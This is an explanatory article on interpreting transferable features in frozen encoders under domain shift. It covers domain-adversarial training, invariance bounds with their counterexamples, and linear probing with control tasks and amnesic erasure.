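# Interpreting Transferable Features When the Data Distribution Changes

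## What are transferable features, and what would it mean to interpret them?

In machine learning, a feature is a property of an input that a model has learned to detect, such as an edge in a photograph, the tense of a verb, or how densely cells are packed in a slice of tissue. A feature is transferable if it remains useful for data or tasks other than those the model learned it from. Much of applied AI relies on transferable features because few hospitals or companies have enough labelled examples to train a large model from scratch. Instead, they take a model that someone else trained on a large, general dataset and build on the features it already computes.

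Interpreting transferable features means finding out which properties the reused model passes on and what happens to them in the new setting. Accuracy figures are not enough to determine this. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a case in which networks trained to recognize pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. Such tokens help at the hospitals that supplied the training images but not at a new one, and testing on more images from the original hospitals would not reveal the problem.

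### From encoder to prediction

Developers reuse the encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers. The list for one input is its embedding, which is commonly a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. "Representation" means the encoder's overall scheme for turning inputs into embeddings. A head, usually a much smaller model, turns the embedding into a prediction.

Training the encoder is the first and most expensive step. A developer picks a task with plenty of data, such as naming the object in a photograph or matching pictures to captions, and adjusts the encoder's weights until it does the task well. (A large encoder or language model trained broadly like this and used for many later tasks is called a foundation model.) The developer then freezes the encoder, meaning its weights no longer change. Someone with a new task runs labelled inputs through it, keeps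 the embeddings, and fits a new head to them.

*FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of models that read images of the retina, follows this recipe. The encoder f turns an image x into an embedding z = f(x), and the head computes a score s = σ(w·z + b). The head multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight from w, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses the logistic function σ to map the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the head changes only w and b. When researchers fit such a head only to look for a property in an embedding, they call it a linear probe.

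Early evidence that frozen features transfer came from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014). In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, they randomly split the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied and froze the first few layers of one network and trained new layers on top to classify the other half. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, layer three slightly less well, and layers four to seven worse still.

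A control, in which the copied layers came from a network trained on the same half of the data, made it possible to distinguish two causes of the drop in performance. Most of the drop came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other in the middle of the network, and from features that had specialized in the original classes near the top. Transfer got worse when one half of the data contained man-made things and the other natural ones, though features learned on dissimilar data could still work better than random ones.

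*Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) traces how researchers tested whether features transfer. Donahue and colleagues, and then Sharif Razavian and colleagues, showed that off-the-shelf features from image networks made strong baselines across many recognition tasks. Kornblith and colleagues later tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also transfer better, and Ericsson and colleagues ran the same kind of test on encoders trained without labels. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers on current frozen encoders score between about 87% and 92% over 11 datasets with only 16 labelled examples per class. However, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) cautions that success on well-curated test sets can overstate how robust frozen features are, since a new linear head cannot realign the encoder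 to a domain that differs a lot from its training data.

### Coordinates without names

Nothing in the recipe makes each number in an embedding stand for one concept, such as "fur" for the 217th and "grass" for the 218th. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a two-line proof for a closely related case. Suppose a head with weights a gives an embedding z the score aᵀz, and let Q be any rotation. Replacing z with Qᵀz and a with Qᵀa gives the score aᵀQQᵀz, which equals aᵀz for every input because QQᵀ is the identity. If one axis represented the object and the other the background, rotating both the embedding and the weights by 45 degrees would make each axis represent a mix of the two without changing any prediction.

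So predictions alone cannot identify one set of axes. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved that, for a large family of models, training determines the representation only up to a linear transformation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already found in experiments that random directions in a network's last feature layer looked as meaningful as the individual coordinates. This is why people who inspect embeddings mostly talk about directions and subspaces, and why a feature needs some outside evidence before anyone can name it.

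This argument applies only where a linear head reads the embedding. Inside a network, the next step is usually a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates changes the result. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) rotated a network's layers, retrained the layers that followed, and found that the original axes did matter. In more recent work on language models, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. An unnamed coordinate may therefore still be interpretable, but someone has to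 examine it to find out what it represents.

### What changes when the data change

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines a domain as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible labels and a probability distribution over the two. Put simply, a domain is a source of data with its own patterns, such as one hospital, one camera or one kind of text. The model learns from data in the source domain, and people use it on data in the target domain. Domain shift is any difference between the two domains' distributions.

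The two main kinds of shift correspond to the two factors in the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x). Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when brightness and contrast differ but a pedestrian still has the same label. Under conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift, p(y | x) changes. In an example from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a model trained before 2023 and asked which team Lionel Messi plays for may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, even though the correct answer has since changed.

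The distinction matters because it determines whether a repair needs labelled target data. Kouw and Loog explain that under covariate shift a developer can, in principle, reweight the source examples to resemble the target without using target labels. Under conditional shift, adaptation is impossible without labelled target data. Real shifts mix the kinds, and sometimes the distinction cannot be drawn. If the source contains no night images, for example, it provides no relation between night images and labels to compare with the target's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measures of conditional shift are ill-defined in such cases.

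Some features remain predictive when the data distribution changes, and others don't. A core feature is relevant to the label in every domain of interest, while a spurious feature predicts the label in the source domain but not in general. Most ImageNet images labeled "butterfly" also show flowers, as Kirichenko and colleagues note, and most images of a tench show a fisherman holding the fish. Flowers and fishermen predict these labels well in such images, but flowers don't help identify a butterfly photographed on a wall.

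### Encoded, used, stable

People who say that a model "has" a feature may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A feature is encoded if it can be read from the embedding. Researchers test this by fitting a small model, called a decoder, to predict the feature from embeddings, then checking it on new inputs. Whether a feature can be read depends on the decoder, and some information can't be recovered by any decoder. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a representation that keeps only the square of a number M. The representation carries information about M, but no decoder can recover M's sign from it.

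A linear readout can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two known quantities through a network with random, untrained weights, and a linear readout recovered them almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. A successful readout therefore shows that the network preserved the information, but says little about what the encoder learned.

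A model uses a feature if its output depends on that feature. We can test this by changing the feature, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Su and Zhang give a short proof that a readable feature need not be used. Suppose the embedding is a pair of unrelated numbers (M, Z) and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. M can be read exactly from the embedding, but changing it while Z stays fixed never alters a prediction.

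The same gap appears in brains. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it. They also caution that a small effect from switching off one component of a network doesn't prove that the component was idle, because later components can partly compensate.

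A feature is stable if it keeps its relation to the label across domains. Decoding and intervention can both succeed within the source domain without showing whether a feature is stable. Testing that requires comparing the feature with correct labels in each domain. Hu and colleagues also urge researchers to look for what stays invariant across conditions, but they mean the mechanism inside the model, which can stay the same even when the feature's relation to the label changes. For example, a classifier could respond to the metal token in the same way at every hospital and be wrong at most of them.

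### Two features, two domains

To make the gaps concrete, suppose the task is to tell cows from camels. The source data are photographs from farms and deserts, and the target data are zoo photographs. The embedding holds two features, each either +1 (pointing to "cow") or −1 (pointing to "camel"). The object feature reflects the animal's shape and agrees with the true label 90% of the time in both the source and the target. The background feature reflects grass or sand and agrees with the label 95% of the time in the source but 50% of the time in the target. Cows and camels are equally common, and the two features err independently.

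Under these assumptions the best possible source head gives each feature a weight equal to its log-odds of being right. That is ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.20, for the object and ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, for the background. The head adds the two weighted features and answers "cow" if the total is positive. When the features agree, the total is about 5.14 in size. When they disagree, the background's 2.94 outweighs the object's 2.20 and the answer matches the background every time. Per 1,000 photographs, the cases fall out like this:

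| Features that point to the true label | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 855 | 450 |
| Object only | 45 | 450 |
| Background only | 95 | 50 |
| Neither | 5 | 50 |

The source head is right in the "both" and "background only" rows, so its accuracy falls from 95% in the source (950 out of 1,000) to 50% in the target (500 out of 1,000), which is no better than chance. Yet the object feature is still fully readable from the embedding, is just as reliable as before, and holds about 43% of the head's total weight.

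Whether the object feature counts as used depends on which output we measure. For a photograph with grass behind the animal, changing the object feature from cow to camel lowers the head's confidence in "cow" from about 99% to about 68%, but the head still answers "cow". An intervention study would therefore find that the feature is used if it tracked scores, but unused if it tracked decisions. Inspecting the weights would suggest something in between.

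If we refit the head on labelled target photographs and leave the encoder unchanged, the background gets zero weight, because its log-odds there are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the head scores 90%. The embedding already contained everything the head needed. Kirichenko and colleagues turned this kind of refit into a repair method for real image classifiers. Source data alone would give no reason to switch to the object-only head, because it scores 90% there, while the original head, which fails on the target, scores 95%.

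The example also shows that the kind of shift depends on whether one looks at the raw inputs or the features. The zoo photographs show covariate shift, because a photograph of a camel on grass is labeled "camel" in both the source and the target. But the same photographs show conditional shift when each is reduced to a pair of features, because "camel shape, grass behind" means a cow 68% of the time in the source and 10% of the time in the target. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, make the general point that an encoder that discards information can break a relation that held for the raw inputs.

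*Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019) created the same problem with real text by mixing two collections of Amazon reviews. In the source, 80% of the reviews from one collection were positive and 80% of those from the other were negative, while in the target both collections were evenly split. Knowing which collection a review came from therefore helped predict its sentiment in the source but not in the target.

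Unlabelled target data may not show which features will transfer. Johansson and colleagues describe a square in which the source occupies the upper-left and lower-right quarters, the target occupies the other two, and the label depends only on whether a point lies in the upper half. In the source, horizontal and vertical position both predict the label perfectly. In the target, the vertical rule still holds, but the horizontal rule learned from the source is always wrong. Horizontal and vertical position each have the same distribution in both domains, so training an encoder to make the domains look alike gives no reason to prefer either one. A single labelled target point would be enough to tell which rule is correct.

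## If features look the same in both domains, do they mean the same thing?

Matching the distribution of embeddings across domains fixes how often each embedding occurs, but not which label goes with it. A head fitted on the source may therefore fail on the target, even if the encoder produces the same mix of embeddings for both. Many methods nonetheless rely on the head working in both domains. They train the encoder until its embeddings have nearly the same distribution in every domain, giving what researchers call a domain-invariant representation. These methods need only unlabelled inputs from the target, which are usually cheap.

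### Training an encoder to hide the domain

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues developed in the mid-2010s, adds a domain classifier to the usual encoder and head. The domain classifier is a small network that takes an embedding and guesses whether the input came from the source or the target. A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs into embeddings.
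2. The head predicts labels for the source embeddings, and its mistakes give a label loss, L_y.
3. The domain classifier guesses the domain of every embedding, and its mistakes give a domain loss, L_d.
4. The head and the domain classifier each adjust their weights to lower their own loss.
5. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower L_y and *raise* L_d.

Ordinary training only ever lowers a loss. To make the encoder raise one, the method puts a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier, a device that *Self-Paced Collaborative and Adversarial Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) also uses. The layer passes embeddings forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −α. With encoder weights θ and step size μ, the update becomes

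θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − α ∂L_d/∂θ),

where α sets how much hiding the domain counts against predicting the label. If all goes well, training settles at a point where the head still predicts source labels and the domain classifier can only guess.

An early result made the approach look promising. In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) used a similar method. Instead of reversing a gradient, they trained the encoder to push the domain classifier's output towards equal probabilities for the two domains. To test the embeddings, they trained a new classifier on 80 images of office objects from Amazon and 80 from a webcam. It identified the correct domain for 99% of the remaining images when it used ordinary embeddings, but only 56% when it used embeddings trained for domain confusion.

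This shows that one kind of classifier, given 160 examples, could find little trace of the domain. A stronger classifier might have found more. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that two distributions can differ even when the domain classifier is completely confused. The result also doesn't show which features survived or whether they still indicated the right objects. Tzeng and colleagues tested recognition on 16 categories for which they had no labelled target examples. From Amazon to webcam images, a network trained on the source alone reached 54.2% accuracy, and domain confusion raised this only to 55.2%. In the other direction, accuracy rose more, from 34.7% to 41.1%. They acknowledged that confusing the domains doesn't guarantee that the classes align, and added a separate loss to transfer similarities between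 categories. With both losses, accuracy from Amazon to webcam images reached 59.3%.

### The bound behind the method

The theoretical case for hiding the domain rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. In the form that Johansson and colleagues use, and leaving out a correction for finite samples, it reads

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ*.

R_T(h) and R_S(h) are the error rates of a classifier h on the target and the source. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two domains differ in how often two available classifiers disagree. It is the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ*, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single available classifier achieves.

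To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most d. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the target error of h is at most its source error, plus d, plus the errors of h* on both domains.

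Domain-adversarial training targets the first two terms. Lowering the label loss reduces R_S, and fooling the domain classifier is meant to reduce d. Measuring λ* requires target labels, so the training objective leaves it out, and the method works only if λ* stays small. Johansson and colleagues proved that adding an encoder can't increase d or decrease λ*. Any head applied to the embeddings is equivalent to a classifier already available on the raw inputs, so the encoder narrows the choice of classifiers.

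In the cow-and-camel example, an encoder that keeps only the background feature aligns the two domains perfectly with 5% source error, while one that keeps only the object feature aligns them just as well with 10%. The training objective therefore favours the background feature, which is useless in the target domain.

### Aligned features with opposite meanings

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which alignment is perfect, source error is zero and every target prediction is wrong. Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, labeled 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are numbers spread evenly between 1 and 2, labeled 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. Answering 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is correct for every raw input in both domains, so λ* is zero.

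Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of embeddings then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier of any strength could tell them apart. Four inputs show what happens to the labels:

| Input | Domain | Embedding | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Source | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.2 | Source | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.2 | Target | 0.2 | 1 |
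| 1.8 | Target | 0.8 | 0 |

A head that predicts 1 only when the embedding is above 1/2 gets every source input right and every target input wrong. Any head's prediction for a given embedding is right in exactly one of the two domains, so its source and target errors always add up to 1, and reducing the source error increases the target error.

The bound still holds here because λ* has risen from 0 to 1, but it permits a target error of 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Zhao and colleagues also proved a version that replaces λ* with the distance between the two domains' labelling rules. This makes the missing condition easier to see, although measuring that distance still requires target labels. The example uses a contrived encoder and doesn't show that training would tend to find one like it. It does show that matching embeddings and a low source error aren't enough to conclude that the head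 will work on the target domain.

Differing label proportions create a problem even without such a contrived encoder. Suppose half of the source examples are positive and 90% of the target examples are. If the embeddings have identical distributions, any head answers "positive" equally often in both domains. It can't match 50% and 90% at once, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind:

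R_S + R_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))².

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Y stands for the labels and Z for the embeddings, and the bound applies when the labels differ between domains at least as much as the embeddings do. The bound can be loose. With perfect alignment in the 50% and 90% case, it only shows that the errors in the two domains sum to at least about 7 points. In the interval example, where labels split evenly in both domains, it gives 0 although the true sum is 1. Perfect alignment therefore forces some error when label proportions differ, and it can cause error even when they are equal.

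Zhao and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training to three collections of handwritten and printed digits whose label proportions differ. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. That fits the theorem, though ordinary overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve.

### What merging inputs does to a feature's meaning

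The encoder in the interval example sends two different inputs, such as −0.2 and 1.8, to the same embedding. As in the zoo photographs, merging inputs can change what a feature means even when every raw input keeps its label. Johansson and colleagues explain that this happens because the label probabilities for an embedding z are an average of p(y | x) over all the inputs that the encoder sends to z, weighted by how common each input is in the domain. Only an encoder that never merges inputs is guaranteed to avoid this, and training an encoder to hide the domain encourages merging.

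Johansson and colleagues also argue that matching distributions is the wrong goal when the domains overlap. They compare two problems. In the first, the source covers every region where target data occur, but in different proportions, so a developer with enough source labels could learn the right answer everywhere. In the second, some target data lie where the source has none. Yet the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, was smaller for the second pair of domains. A developer needs to know whether the source contains labelled examples of what the target contains, and a distance between distributions can be a poor guide to that.

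### Failures on coloured digits and tissue images

These arguments don't establish how often real networks fail in these ways. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues studied this in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, for a harder task in which the developer has several source domains but no target data. They split a model's error on new domains into parts by fitting extra heads for diagnosis. One head, fitted with labels from the new domains, shows whether the embeddings there still separate the classes. Another, fitted on old and new domains together, shows whether any single head could work well on both. The remaining error comes from the head learned in training.

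The first dataset was a version of Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with artificial colours. Each domain had its own random colour code for the digits. Most methods made the training domains indistinguishable, but new domains could still be told apart, and error on them was usually above 80%. The embeddings still separated the digits well within each domain, so the errors came from a mismatch between the embeddings and the head, not from lost information. One method, which penalized statistical dependence between embeddings and domains, achieved invariance on new domains too, with 9% error, when the penalty had the right strength. A stronger penalty destroyed useful information and raised the error on the training domains.

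The pattern was different on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals. Training made all the hospitals, including the held-out ones, harder to tell apart, but the degree of invariance did not correlate with error. For the better models, the largest part of the error arose because no linear head could separate the classes well in a held-out hospital's embeddings.

Galstyan and colleagues then froze an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs and fitted only a head. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in its embeddings, but error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch on the tissue images. The two networks also differed in design and training data, so the comparison can't show that invariance caused the higher error, and the researchers say the causal link is unclear. It does show that embeddings in which hospitals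 are easy to tell apart can still support a good tumour classifier.

### Can anyone see what was transferred?

Some researchers have tried to visualize the knowledge that adaptation transfers. In *Visualizing Adapted Knowledge in Domain Transfer* (2021), Hou and Zheng alter a copy of a target image until the source model's output for the copy is similar to the adapted model's output for the original. The changes represent the difference between the two models. In their experiments, the altered images took on the style of the source domain. Xiao, Ding and Liu, in *Visualizing Transferred Knowledge* (2023), instead learn prototypes, which are vectors that represent typical parts of a category, and show the source and target image patches that match each one.

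Image translation shows a change that is sufficient to bring the two models' outputs together, but other changes might do the same, and the models can agree on a wrong answer. Matched patches are easier to check. In the interval example, a prototype at 0.8 would pair source inputs of class 1 with target inputs of class 0. Anyone who knew what the target inputs were would spot the mismatch, but they would be supplying the target labels that the method lacked. This can work well for photographs of mugs and keyboards, and less well for images that only a specialist can read.

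Automatic checks have the same problem. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that developers currently have no practical way to check whether distribution matching has found the true invariant features. It offers a partial check, which depends on a stricter kind of invariance.

### Matching features class by class

A conditionally invariant component is a feature φ(x) whose distribution within each class, p(φ(x) | y), is the same in every domain. The embedding in the interval example is not conditionally invariant, because it maps inputs of class 1 above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. Wu and colleagues call a feature "label-flipping" when its correlation with the label changes sign like this. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that many adaptation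 methods assume some features stay stable within classes.

A developer can look for such features by collecting several labelled source domains and penalizing the encoder whenever embeddings of the same class differ between them. This requires no target data, so the developer has to extrapolate that the features also stay the same in the target. This extrapolation becomes more plausible as the source domains become more varied. However, the encoder may discard features that differ among the sources but would have helped in the target.

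Wu and colleagues try to recover some of that loss with a combined method. They first find a conditionally invariant component and use it as a stand-in for the missing target labels. Then they match the *joint* distribution of the new features and the stand-in across one source and the target. A label-flipping feature goes with opposite values of the stand-in in the two domains, so it can't pass. They compared the methods on synthetic data with eleven source domains, in which 6 of the 18 input coordinates were label-flipping between the main source and the target:

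| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on one source | 97.9% | 58.9% |
| Matching overall distributions | 93.5% | 34.5% |
| Matching within classes across sources | 82.2% | 81.8% |
| Combined method | 88.8% | 85.4% |

Matching overall distributions did worse than guessing because it put large weights on the label-flipping coordinates. However, Wu and colleagues built this test to provoke that failure, and label-flipping features don't always cause it. On rotated digits with a white bar that switched sides between the classes, matching overall distributions scored 91.0% on the target, compared with 87.8% for ordinary training and 93.5% for the combined method.

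Their results on Camelyon17 are harder to interpret. Matching within classes scored 71.1% at the test hospital, about the same as ordinary training at 70.3%. With a separate pool of unlabelled images from that hospital, matching overall distributions scored 81.2% and the combined method scored 82.7%. With the test images themselves, again without labels, they scored 88.7% and 91.9%. But these two methods also used colour augmentation, which randomly changes the colours of the training images, and matching within classes didn't, so some of the improvement over 71% may come from the augmentation. Comparing the two methods with each other is fairer, but their 1.5-point gap with the separate pool is small compared with the spread of 5 to 8 points between runs.

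The partial check for failure uses a conditionally invariant classifier as a reference. If label proportions are equal in both domains, the reference has the same error rate in both. So if another classifier disagrees with the reference much more often in the target than in the source, that classifier's error has probably risen. Wu and colleagues prove that the rise in disagreement differs from the rise in error by at most twice the reference's error in the source.

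Suppose the reference is wrong 5% of the time, and disagreement rises from 6% in the source to 40% in the target. The other classifier's error must have risen by at least 24 points, which is the 34-point rise in disagreement minus a margin of 10 points. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the margin is 40 points, and we can't conclude from the same figures that the error rose at all. The experiments support this. On rotated digits, where the reference was more than 90% accurate, the estimate closely tracked the true target accuracy. On the synthetic data, where the reference was about 80% accurate, the estimate was far too high until the check was limited to inputs on which the reference was confident. All of this assumes that the reference is invariant in the target.

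### Which kind of invariance fits which problem

Matching overall distributions and matching within classes generally contradict each other when label proportions differ, so a developer has to choose. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that the right choice depends on what causes what. They consider spurious factors that affect the input without causing the label, such as the lighting in the room where a nurse photographs a patient's retina. Ideally, an embedding would stay exactly the same if someone changed only the spurious factor. Nobody can usually test that directly, because the factors are unknown, but it has consequences that show up in data. Under their assumptions, which let the link between the spurious factors and the label vary by domain while the causal relations stay fixed, there are three types of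 problem:

| Causal structure | Example | What should match across domains |
|---|---|---|
| The label affects the input | Eye disease changes a retinal photograph | Embeddings within each class |
| The input affects the label, and a hidden factor links the label to the spurious factors | Readers judge whether a product review is helpful | Embeddings overall |
| The input includes both causes and effects of the label | Medical tests predict a disease | Labels for a given embedding |

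Domain-adversarial training enforces the condition for product reviews, and it can do harm when applied to the retinal photographs. A clinic with more sick patients *should* produce more embeddings that indicate disease, and forcing the overall distributions to match pushes the encoder to obscure that difference. Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong condition may make a model depend more on spurious factors. They also suggest that this explains why matching within classes consistently beat matching overall in earlier experiments by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, since most benchmarks have the same causal structure as the retinal photographs.

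An embedding can satisfy the right statistical condition and still respond to spurious factors such as lighting. Satisfying the condition also doesn't always produce a reliable predictor. With retinal photographs, a prediction head on a truly invariant embedding can get worse only to the extent that label proportions change. Product reviews offer no such guarantee, because the relation between text and label may itself vary by domain. Wang and Veitch find that training on altered inputs whose labels certainly haven't changed, such as retinal photographs at different brightness levels, suits all three structures. This requires someone who knows which alterations preserve the label.

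More recent theoretical work examines how much a few target labels can help. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, observe that ordinary training on source data often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the available sources usually don't determine which features are invariant, and because the invariant features may predict poorly in the particular target. In their analysis, which covers linear regression, a developer uses causal knowledge to list feature sets that might be invariant, fits one predictor to each on plentiful source data, and uses a small labelled target sample to choose among them.

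In a skin-cancer example, the developer knows that the causes of the disease predict it in the same way in the source and target patient populations, but doesn't know whether one informative symptom does too. There are therefore two candidate predictors, one that uses the symptom and one that doesn't. Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of labelled target patients needed to choose between them is inversely proportional to the gap between their errors on the target population. With many fewer labels than that, no algorithm can reliably do as well as the better predictor, even with unlimited source data. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so a few labels help most when wrongly trusting the symptom would do the most harm.

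## Can a model carry a feature that it does not use?

A model can carry a feature that it does not use. Image classifiers often fail on unfamiliar data even though their embeddings contain the feature they need, because the head gives that feature too little weight. Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, which Galstyan and colleagues also used to separate an encoder's errors from a head's. But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, so the strength of this evidence depends on the controls.

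### How to probe an embedding

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to track how well the layers of an image network separate the classes, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) recounts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's embeddings carry each word's part of speech. The procedure is:

1. Collect sentences in which someone has marked every word as a noun, verb and so on.
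2. Run the sentences through the frozen model and save the embedding h of each word at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, softmax(Ah + b), which gives a probability for each part of speech. Only A and b change.
4. Measure accuracy on new sentences and compare it with always guessing the most common answer.

The probe is deliberately simple. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an embedding preserves its whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. A high score may then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the encoder learned.

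To check for this, they built control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowing English doesn't help here. A probe can only recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

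| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about the same on the real task, but the large nonlinear one does almost as well on a nonsense task. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe reads part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

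*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for rewarding pure memorization, because they give a word like "love" only one tag, while in real English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that embeddings themselves encode word identity, so success on random tags cannot be credited to the probe alone. But *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity and a rival control mostly lead to the same conclusions about which probes are better, and it recommends using some control rather than none.

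A low probe score is also hard to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each of its probes 1,000 times on shuffled answers to estimate chance performance. It cautions that a score near chance shows only that these probes recovered little information, since the information may still be present in another form.

### Erasing a feature to see whether it matters

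Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a feature is encoded. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. They fitted a linear probe for the property, projected the embeddings to remove the probe's directions, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could predict the property better than guessing. Then they passed the cleaned embeddings to the rest of the model.

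Deleting directions does some damage whatever they encode, so the experiment included a control in which the same number of random directions were deleted. The model was BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. With its embeddings intact, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly when the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasing | After random deletion |
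|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, far more than random deletion did. Erasing dependency information lowered it by 87 points, but this result is much weaker than it looks, because deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings does nearly as much harm.

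When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random deletion. The property was therefore slightly useful in this setting, although it was almost unused when the words were visible. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one. A feature should therefore be described as unused only at a particular layer and for a particular task.

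Larger language models also show a gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into many learned features and switched some of them off. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Switching off the same number of features flipped 6% of outputs when they mattered only to the probe and 1% when they were chosen at random.

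Part of the explanation is that the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which the property moves the embedding. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out the algebra. For two classes, a standard linear probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the classes' average embeddings and Σ is the covariance within classes. Suppose coordinate 1 holds the property plus noise, and coordinate 2 holds only noise, almost identical to the noise in coordinate 1. The probe subtracts coordinate 2 to cancel the noise, so w points roughly along (1, −1), but changing the property moves the embedding along (1, 0). Pushing the embedding along w therefore also changes coordinate 2, which is unrelated to the property.

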